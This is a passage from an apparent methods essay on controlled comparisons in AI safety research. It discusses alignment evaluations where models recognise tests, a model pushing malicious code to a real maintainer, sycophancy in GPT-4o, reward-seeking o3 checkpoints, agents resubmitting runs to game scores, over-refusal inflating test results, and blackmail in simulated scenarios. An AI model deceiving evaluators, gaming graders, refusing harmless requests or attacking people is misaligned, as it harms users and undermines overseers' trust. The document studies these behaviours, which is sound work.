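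AISI then gave eight recent models 100 simulated tasks of the same kind, without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

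The models also differ in many parts of their training, so even if none of them had suspected a test, nobody could tell which part made the newer ones safer.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting a test of its alignment. This can bias the result the other way, making the model look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack a target it thinks is imaginary when it would have left a real person alone. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

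Mythos 5 called the people it attacked in July "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the incident. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly at the same point, it usually said attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

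The replays follow the same principle as training two copies of one checkpoint, because everything up to the chosen moment is identical except the added evidence. They make it hard to excuse Mythos 5 by saying it sincerely thought nobody was real, but they do not settle why Opus 5.5 refrained, because it mentioned alignment tests more often in the replays too.

### Separating better behaviour from better recognition

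Researchers have several ways to tell whether a model has improved or just recognises tests more often, but none is conclusive. The easiest is to count how often the model mentions a test, but this misses a lot. Mythos 5 mentioned one in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The true rate of recognition during the task could lie between these figures or outside them, because the question itself may have prompted the idea.

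Dropping the conversations in which a model mentions being tested can bias the comparison. If the trained model mentions it in the crudest scenarios and the control model never does, dropping those conversations leaves the two arms with different questions. It would be fairer to drop a question from both arms whenever any model mentions being tested in reply to it, though this would still miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

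The laboratory could also control recognition directly by telling the models in both arms, in a random half of the conversations, that they are being tested. If the trained models still lie less than the control models when both are told, a difference in recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If no model in either arm lies when told, the laboratory has learned only that both groups behave well in an announced test.

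Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, and this result is more convincing than good behaviour in an obvious test because the models could not reliably tell the set-up from real deployment. But the same set-up may not fool the next generation of models. In AISI's later tests, the newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested.

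Misbehaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. A model that attacks even though it suspects its alignment is being tested has plainly failed, but one that refrains may or may not have improved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use.

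### When the measure leaves out the harm

Blinding doesn't help if the laboratory measures the wrong thing. Elixir of vitriol cleaned the mouths of Lind's patients and did nothing else for them, so a surgeon who looked only at mouths would have recommended it.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

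OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

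A larger A/B test would have given the same misleading result with less statistical uncertainty, because people often like agreeable answers. The update had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the new version partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to get. In its first post about the problem, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

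OpenAI tested each change in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined. A factorial design could have revealed this, but only if it had measured sycophancy.

### Held-out measures and preregistration

A held-out measure is one that a method's developers neither train on nor consult while improving the method. In the anti-scheming study, different researchers built the test situations independently of the training situations and by different methods. The models could not have done well by memorising the tests, though they could still have recognised that they were being tested.

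Keeping a measure held out takes some work when the training data come from the internet. Chang and colleagues found that some of their test prompts also appeared in the data they used to train their models to refuse. They dropped a prompt when more than half of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example (a token is a word or part of a word). This and a search for exact copies removed 194 of 6,532 prompts, and they dropped another 46 that used the same templates. Such overlap matters most when it is greater in one arm. If the honesty dialogues contain some of the test conversations and the ordinary dialogues do not, the models trained on the honesty dialogues may have memorised a few right answers without becoming more honest in general.

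Laboratories also need to choose the main measure before they see the results, because testing many measures produces false alarms, just as comparing many pairs of arms does. With 20 independent measures, a method that does nothing has a 64% chance of looking significant on at least one, so a laboratory that can choose its main measure afterwards will usually be able to report an effect that doesn't exist. Preregistration, which means recording the plan in advance as Vaid did, prevents this.

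Chang and colleagues also registered predictions, and some of them failed. They predicted that WildGuard would agree with the hand labels at least 90% of the time in their first audit, and the figure was 88%. They also promised to replace WildGuard and relabel every answer if its accuracy fell below 75% on any model. They then changed this rule to use weighted accuracy, because they had deliberately filled the sample with hard cases. WildGuard passed under the new rule, with 78% on its worst model, but would have failed under the old one on six of the 15 models. The change was reasonable, and they made it before labelling anything, so they could not have chosen it to save WildGuard from failing.

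They broke another of their rules outright. Before training the models for the main study, they tried to reproduce a published model, and promised to stop and investigate if any of seven refusal rates was more than 3 points off. One was off by 5.2 points, and they carried on before finding the cause. They recorded the decision and their reasons, one of which was that two of their own seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same prompts. Because the plan was preregistered, a reader can see that they departed from it and decide whether the reasons are good enough.

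Registering a main measure in advance would not have saved OpenAI, which could have registered user approval and reported a success. A laboratory also needs to look for harms it has not thought to measure. Lind noticed that one of his patients on vinegar had diarrhoea, although he was not testing for it, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off about the new GPT-4o. A vague impression is hard to weigh against favourable numbers, but a laboratory can make it more precise by giving the testers unlabelled pairs of answers from the old and new models and asking which one seems off. If they pick the new model's answer in 70 of 100 pairs, the laboratory should find out what bothers them before it releases the model.

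## What have controlled comparisons of safety training found?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

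Two control arms narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the bad behaviour, so practice at programming was not responsible. Neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the security holes were not enough by themselves. The behaviour seems to come from training models to give people insecure code without an innocent reason. With only the secure-code control, Betley and colleagues could not have told whether the security holes or the apparent ill will mattered.

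The models in the educational arm could still have learned the same bad behaviour but tied it to the educational framing, in which case ordinary questions would not bring it out. Asking them questions with the same framing would test for this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which Betley co-wrote, is about hidden behaviour of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that giving a model an excuse for bad behaviour during training can still have undesirable effects.

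### Removing biology from pretraining

A safety method can also change the text used to pretrain a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether leaving knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's pretraining text keeps the model ignorant of it. The question matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to undo its refusals.

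O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in a main stage and 50 billion of better-quality text in a final stage. They tested two filters. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage. The lenient filter passed those documents to a small classifier, which restored some of them. They tried both filters in both stages, in a two-by-two factorial design, and trained an unfiltered model as the control. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

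| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Biothreat questions right | General questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The biothreat questions are harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge, and guessing would get about 25% of them right. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

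Each recipe has only one model, but the four filtered models score within 1.1 points of each other and at least 8.7 points below the unfiltered one. If scores varied by several points between runs, four models would be unlikely to agree so closely. However, O'Brien and colleagues released only one checkpoint from the end of the main stage for each filter, so the four models probably come from two pretraining runs rather than four independent ones. With two filtered runs and one unfiltered run, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below one third. The size of the gap is much more persuasive than any test on so few runs.

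The results on general questions are harder to interpret. One of the four tests in that average asks for the last word of a passage. The model with strict filtering throughout scored 47% on it, and the model with the lenient filter in the final stage scored 54%. There is no obvious reason why a more lenient biology filter late in training would raise this score by 7 points. If chance can change a score that much, these data cannot rule out modest damage to general ability.

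O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biothreats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. The researchers attacked each model four times, so their error bands show variation between attacks, not between pretraining runs.

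The strict filter must have removed a lot of harmless science along with the dangerous passages. A sham filter that removed as many documents on some other subject would show whether losing that much text matters in itself, but the general scores make this unlikely. The lenient filter is more informative because it worked nearly as well while removing only about half as many documents in the final stage. The text that matters is therefore probably in the documents both filters removed.

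O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was put in the prompt. They also suspect that filtering works for facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, because other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a tendency rather than a body of facts. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, much of it about AI going wrong, and might learn to behave the way it describes. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of the same size as O'Brien's and varied only the text about AI. For two of them, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, that made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model short dilemmas with two possible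 actions and recorded how often it chose the harmful one.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picks at random makes the harmful choice 50% of the time. The 45% for the unchanged text therefore shows only a slight preference for the good option, and the 51% may show no preference.

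Each arm had one training run, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The published error bars cover variation across eight prompt wordings but don't measure variation between runs. If runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The rise from 45% to 51% could then easily be chance, while the fall to 31% would be nearly three standard deviations and the fall to 9% more than seven.

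The control arm also reused its main pretraining from an earlier project by O'Brien and colleagues. Mr Ives had the same difficulty when he compared his cider cruise with his previous one. However, Tice and colleagues also made versions that start from the control arm's checkpoint and add the synthetic documents only in the last 9% or 1% of training. The documents about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices in these versions too, so an unlucky control run cannot explain the whole effect.

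The arm with misbehaving AI is more useful as a control than as a test of whether bad examples do harm. It contains the same amount of synthetic text as the arm with well-behaved AI, written by the same models about the same dilemmas, but the AI makes the opposite choice at the end. The 42-point gap between the arms therefore cannot come from training on text about AI dilemmas in general.

After all four models went through identical post-training, the control model, trained on text about misbehaving AI, made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on unchanged text. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best, making harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged-text model. But some of that 25-point advantage may come from extra training on AI dilemmas, regardless of how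 the AI behaves in them.

A laboratory that will post-train its models should post-train every arm before comparing them. Work by Lu and colleagues (2026) supports this. According to Chang and colleagues, that work found that branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their text refused differently after identical post-training.

The most serious doubt about Tice's result is whether the test shows how a model would act. The drop from 40% to 6% on dilemmas that had no synthetic documents rules out simple memorising. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of dilemmas in the same two-option format, and the synthetic documents explain why the AI in the story rejected the bad option. A model could learn from this which option sounds like the right answer without becoming any less likely to do harm when it has tools and a task. Tice and colleagues accept that their test measures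 tendencies rather than what a model would do, and say that models this small cannot manage more realistic tests.

Tice and colleagues call the loss of general ability minimal, because the average over seven tests fell by only 2 to 4 points. But when documents about well-behaved AI were included throughout pretraining, the score fell from 85% to 74% on one reasoning test and from 66% to 55% on another. Adding the documents late avoided most of the first drop and part of the second. They lacked the resources to repeat runs with other seeds, so they cannot say how much of these drops was caused by the documents and how much was due to chance.

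### One o3 run and two opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to satisfy its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims only to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to satisfy the developer.

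They separated the two by teaching copies of a checkpoint opposite beliefs. One copy learned from thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned from documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. They did this with an early and a late checkpoint from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training.

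| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each arm serves as the sham training for the other, since the documents match in amount and form and only the preferences are swapped. A comparison with the untouched checkpoint would have been badly misleading, because in the early checkpoint both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its starting rate, including the set in which the grader rewards finishing at all costs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' frequent discussion of honesty made the model more honest in general.

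The researchers first tried a simpler design, changing the model's belief about one party at a time. It failed when they tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, because the models responded about equally to everyone. For example, one that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other removes this confounder.

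For a broader measurement, they used harmless habits such as writing single or double quotation marks. They took six pairs of parties, three habits and both directions, which makes 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. They measured the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move:

gap = logit(rate of the habit when the grader wants it and the other party does not) − logit(rate when the other party wants it and the grader does not)

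On the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the promise-breaking gap is 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the increase does not depend on the choice of scale.

The gaps in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the model became more sensitive to the grader in particular. The pattern alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a later checkpoint might remember the documents better, which would enlarge any preference the model already had. The gaps between the other parties started small, so they would still be small after growing in this way. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and found that neither accounts for the change.

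Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average gap rose between the early and late checkpoints at 1.000 for every pairing with the grader. That figure applies only to these checkpoints. All 144 fine-tuned models come from one reinforcement-learning run, so they cannot show how often such runs make a model more eager to please its grader, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The study also had no control run of the same length with a different kind of reward.

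A second comparison, which helps a little, used two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one coding habit, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points. The gap was larger in both cheating versions, but the controls were the untouched originals. Reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating is impossible might have had some of the same effect.

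### Did the AI agents and the researchers compete on equal terms?

The contest between AI agents and 28 human researchers was a different kind of comparison, because the arms were sources of ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8. Both sides worked on the same small open models, under the same rules about data, and had to improve the same tests. The score for one test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

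share closed = (trained score − untrained score)/(1 − untrained score)

If training raises a model's test score from 0.6 to 0.8, it achieves a one-half share of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of three to five such shares, so shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43. A method gets zero overall if it brings no improvement on any single one of the tests, or if it clearly damages the model's general ability.

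The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for cheating on a task's reward. The human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, though the two sides did not have equal resources.

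| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours on each failure | Up to eight hours on each idea |
| Methods tried | 44 to 221 for each failure | 30 ideas for seven failures |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt, plus the other agents' scores and code | None |
| Cost of labour | About $4 an hour for each agent | $150 an hour |

The researchers had more money than the agents. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models, while four or five human ideas cost up to about $5,000. But the agents had far more attempts, which alone could determine which side won. If both sides drew ideas from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about 1.

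That advantage is partly real, because testing 150 methods will turn up better ones, and partly luck in the scoring. Some of the agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating, of which 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The human ideas had less chance to benefit from luck, because Chen and colleagues trained each with three seeds.

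Feedback probably mattered as much as the number of attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero. An agent with such a result could lower the learning rate and try again. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method are both built on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The human author had written that the settings were starting values to tune, but had no chance to do so.

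So the contest shows that a cheap search with feedback can beat expert advice without feedback, which is useful for a laboratory to know. It doesn't show that the agents have better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they call the human entries "one-shot methods" in their revised abstract.

Two other experiments in the same work make much fairer comparisons. In the first, agents ran 30 new searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, with the same budget and target models. The results were similar. In the second, on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of agents with no human idea, seven whose members all started from the same human idea, and seven whose members each started from a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead,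 but the difference was well within the margin of error.

With seven runs per arm, the power formula gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit from human ideas. Teams with five different ideas explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods their choices were no more varied than those of the other teams. In the second half of the search, all the teams had settled on much the same kind of method.

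### When the tests and the audit disagree

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents, which were trying to improve scores on the other tests. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The researchers also used Petri, an automatic audit in which one model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The audit catches methods that teach a model to do well only on familiar questions.

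The deception audit covered methods from different places in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the very bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the top method 5.7. The tests therefore separated useless methods from useful ones, but the audit found no detectable difference between the middle method and the top one. Most of the agents' later progress on deception may have been limited to the tests. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the top method scored 2.1 and the middle method 2.5.

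The disagreement is worse when the agents have only one test to improve on. One team worked on a single prompt-injection test and closed 71% of the gap. On two other tests of the same failure, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12%). Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak test, also improved their results on their own test but on average gained almost nothing on the others. A laboratory that compares two methods on one test may therefore learn only which method suits that test better.

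A method can also score well on a single test by refusing everything. On one of the jailbreak tests, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted.

The check on general ability was also imprecise, and could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them, but each drop was within its margin of error. The ten results aren't independent, because they involve only five different starting models. Ten independent scores would all fall by chance about once in 1,000 times, and five would do so about once in 32. Some loss of ability is still a likelier explanation than chance. The first version of the paper said that the methods worked "while preserving general capability",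 and the revised version says "largely preserving".

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on a combined audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison was uneven because Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets and chose the one that scored best on the same kind of audit, so the 65% is probably too favorable. A new audit that neither side had used for selection would give a fairer comparison.

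### How often do researchers repeat the training?

In these few studies, researchers repeated training when it took few resources, but the sample is too small to show how common repeated runs are in AI safety research as a whole. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds for each combination of model and data, and Chen and colleagues used three seeds for each human idea and seven teams for each arm of the jailbreak experiment. Tice and colleagues had one pretraining run per arm, and Højmark and colleagues had one reinforcement-learning run altogether.

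Chang and colleagues write that earlier studies of how chance affects safety varied a random seed after pretraining, or the last part of one pretraining run, but never a whole pretraining run. Their own study avoided most of the computation by starting from 75 base models that other researchers had pretrained and released. They also used three of those models to compare two safety datasets, with two post-training seeds per model on each dataset. This gave six runs per dataset on the same base models, which is a good design for comparing safety methods, although they used it to check that their main result did not depend on the safety data.

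The same study shows how using a single model per arm can bias a test of jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues selected the 10% of their harmful requests that most often got past one model and tried them on others. Models from another pretraining run on the same text complied with these requests about 7% less often, although nothing had been done to make them safer. So if a laboratory collects the attacks that work best on its control model and uses them on both arms, a treated model from a different pretraining run will look safer even if the treatment does nothing. If both models start from the same base, the bias from this source is below 1%.

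The best single attack is even less stable. Of 91 templates for wrapping a harmful request, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, and in 67% of pairs that shared a base model but had different post-training seeds. A report that a safety method defeats the strongest known attack may therefore hold for one trained model but not another.

| Comparison | What was equal | Runs per arm | Result | Strongest remaining rival explanation |
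|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, secure code, and insecure code framed as educational (Betley and colleagues) | Type of task | Several base models | Broad misbehaviour only after insecure code without the innocent framing | The framed arm learned the behaviour too, but shows it only when a prompt carries the framing |
| Filtered and unfiltered pretraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | Model design, number of tokens | One unfiltered; four filtered models, probably from two pretraining runs | Biothreat score of 39.7% unfiltered, 29.9% to 31.0% filtered | The filters also removed harmless science |
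| Pretraining text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | Model design, nearly all other text | One | Harmful choices: 45% with unchanged text, 31% with it removed, 51% with bad examples, 9% with good examples | The model learned which option sounds right in a written dilemma |
| Early and late o3 checkpoints (Højmark and colleagues) | Training run, amount and form of the documents | One o3 run; one fine-tuned model per belief | Gap in promise-breaking of 16 points early, 78 points late | Something peculiar to this run, or better memory for the documents |
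| Original models and versions that learned to cheat (Højmark and colleagues) | Base model, documents | One on each of two base models | Gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points and from 2 to 15 | Any reinforcement learning on programming has this effect |
| AI agents and human researchers (Chen and colleagues) | Target models, tests, rules about data | Best of 44 to 221 methods, against 30 ideas with three seeds each | Agents' best method ahead on all seven failures | More attempts, and feedback after each one |
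| Teams of agents with and without human ideas (Chen and colleagues) | Agents, budget, target model | Seven | No detectable difference | Too few runs to detect a moderate benefit |

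## What can be learned when full-size training runs cannot be repeated?

Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per arm, even though their models were fairly small. A leading model costs so much more to train that its developer usually does only one run, with no control arm.

König and colleagues describe three substitutes for the experiment such a developer would like to do. Researchers can experiment on a cheaper stand-in, such as a small model, compare models that other people have already trained, or treat different pieces of training data within one run as if they were separate patients. König and colleagues judge each substitute by four kinds of validity, which they adapted from the social sciences. The examples in the table are for a laboratory that wants to know whether the honesty dialogues would make its largest model lie less.

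| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a study of the honesty dialogues could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate is reliable despite chance | Each arm has one run, and runs vary by more than the effect |
| Internal | The treatment caused the difference | The honesty-trained models also had newer software |
| External | The effect also holds for the model that matters | The dialogues work on a small model but not on the largest one |
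| Construct | The treatment and the measure match the question | The models answer written dilemmas, and nobody observes how they act |

### Small models as stand-ins

A laboratory can do enough small training runs to get a precise, unconfounded answer, but only about small models. To apply that answer to a large model, the laboratory has to assume that the effect is the same at every size or changes with size in a regular way.

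Suppose a laboratory tests the honesty dialogues on models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters, with eight runs per arm at each size, and finds that they reduce lying by 10, 8 and 6 points. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The benefit shrinks by 2 points each time the model triples in size, so if that trend continues, it reaches zero at 243 billion parameters. But the standard error of that prediction is 4.3 points. After 48 training runs, the laboratory still can't tell whether the dialogues would reduce lying by 8 points in a model of that size or increase it by 8, and even that range assumes the trend continues.

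Extrapolation works for some results. König and colleagues cite the developers of a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, who accurately predicted its performance from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts are most reliable for how well a model predicts text. They often fail when the training recipe changes as well as the size, for example when the mix of training text is different. Some abilities also don't appear below a certain size, so small models can't show what affects them. For instance, a model too small to recognise a test can't show whether a safety method teaches larger models to behave well only in tests.

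Checking whether an extrapolation from small runs is sound requires trying the method on a larger model, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

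share recovered = (strong model's score after training − weak model's score)/(strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Both groups used chat tasks and two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and half a billion parameters. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse.

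Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The method could still have a useful effect there, since Anthropic gives no margin of error that would rule one out. The result also doesn't show that size was the obstacle, because Sonnet 4 and the Qwen models had different developers and training systems.

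Anthropic suggests that the trial may have been too limited, since it tested a single idea and used a simple scoring method. But it also warns that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The weaker result in coding fits this second explanation, because it appeared without a move to a larger model.

Anthropic recommends letting the agents test their ideas on several kinds of task while still developing them. A laboratory can also search on the target model itself, as Chen and colleagues did in their final experiment, but only if the training is short enough to repeat dozens of times.

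### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

Researchers can also substitute a treatment that takes less compute. Learning what certain documents do in pretraining would require pretraining again, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the documents instead. This lets them study the full-size model. The main risk is to construct validity, because fine-tuning is not the treatment they asked about.

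König and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning experiments overestimate how much private text a model leaks. Fine-tuning usually takes the model through the same documents several times, whereas pretraining typically uses each document once, and the model tends to forget the early ones. A developer who relied on these experiments might accept a needless loss of performance to protect privacy.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested a compromise called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how much each parameter changes, and add those changes to the finished model:

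grafted model = finished model + (base model after the documents − base model before them)

This method needs no new post-training, and a laboratory can add the same changes to every later checkpoint. Nutter and colleagues compared it with native training, their term for the usual shortcut of training the finished model directly.

Native training does some strange damage. The documents often describe invented companies as real, and a model that learns from them also becomes readier to believe in other invented things. After native training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before either. If such a model then lies, researchers can't easily tell whether the documents taught it to deceive or only confused it. (This is less of a worry for the copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues taught opposite beliefs, because both copies should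 have suffered similar damage.)

Nutter and colleagues also ran the real procedure to see how well the two shortcuts imitate it. They trained the base model on documents that encourage concern for animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They trained the control model on ordinary web text instead, then gave it the same post-training. The figures are averages over two seeds.

| | Control | Real procedure | Graft | Native training |
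|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare (0 to 100) | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| School mathematics problems right | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Consistency of preferences (0 to 100) | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

Grafting came closer to the real procedure than native training did in mathematics and consistency, but not in concern for animal welfare, the behaviour the documents were supposed to produce. The real procedure raised that concern by 17 points, native training by 37 and grafting by 43.

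The graft was less accurate in a test more relevant to safety. Another group had released versions of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Some had been trained on documents based on a constitution for AI behaviour before post-training, and others had not. The table shows how often each model used blackmail in a simulated scenario.

| Stage | Control | Documents before post-training | Graft |
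|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Someone who had only the control and the graft would conclude that the documents reduce blackmail by about 45 points in the final model, but the real reduction was 12.5 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the reduction was 5.5 points, which could be chance with 400 answers per model. Post-training had undone most of the benefit, and the graft did not show this because it adds the documents' effect after post-training. Lind made a similar mistake when he tested fresh juice and recommended boiled juice.

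Grafts can also understate an effect. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B natively on bad medical advice, 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the graft at normal strength, only 0.13% were. When they added the changes at three times that strength, the figure rose to 15.8%. So a laboratory can't correct a graft's result by a fixed factor. Nutter and colleagues suggest using grafts to see the direction of an effect before running the real procedure. This seems reasonable, although a graft at normal strength would have shown almost none of the misalignment caused by the medical advice.

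### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers who can't train large models can compare models that others have released, much as Mr Ives compared deaths on his ship with deaths on other ships. Released models differ in many ways at once, and many of these differences correlate with release date. A newer model may have a better design, but its developer has usually also chosen newer training text, which increasingly resembles the tests, so release date confounds any comparison of designs.

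Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

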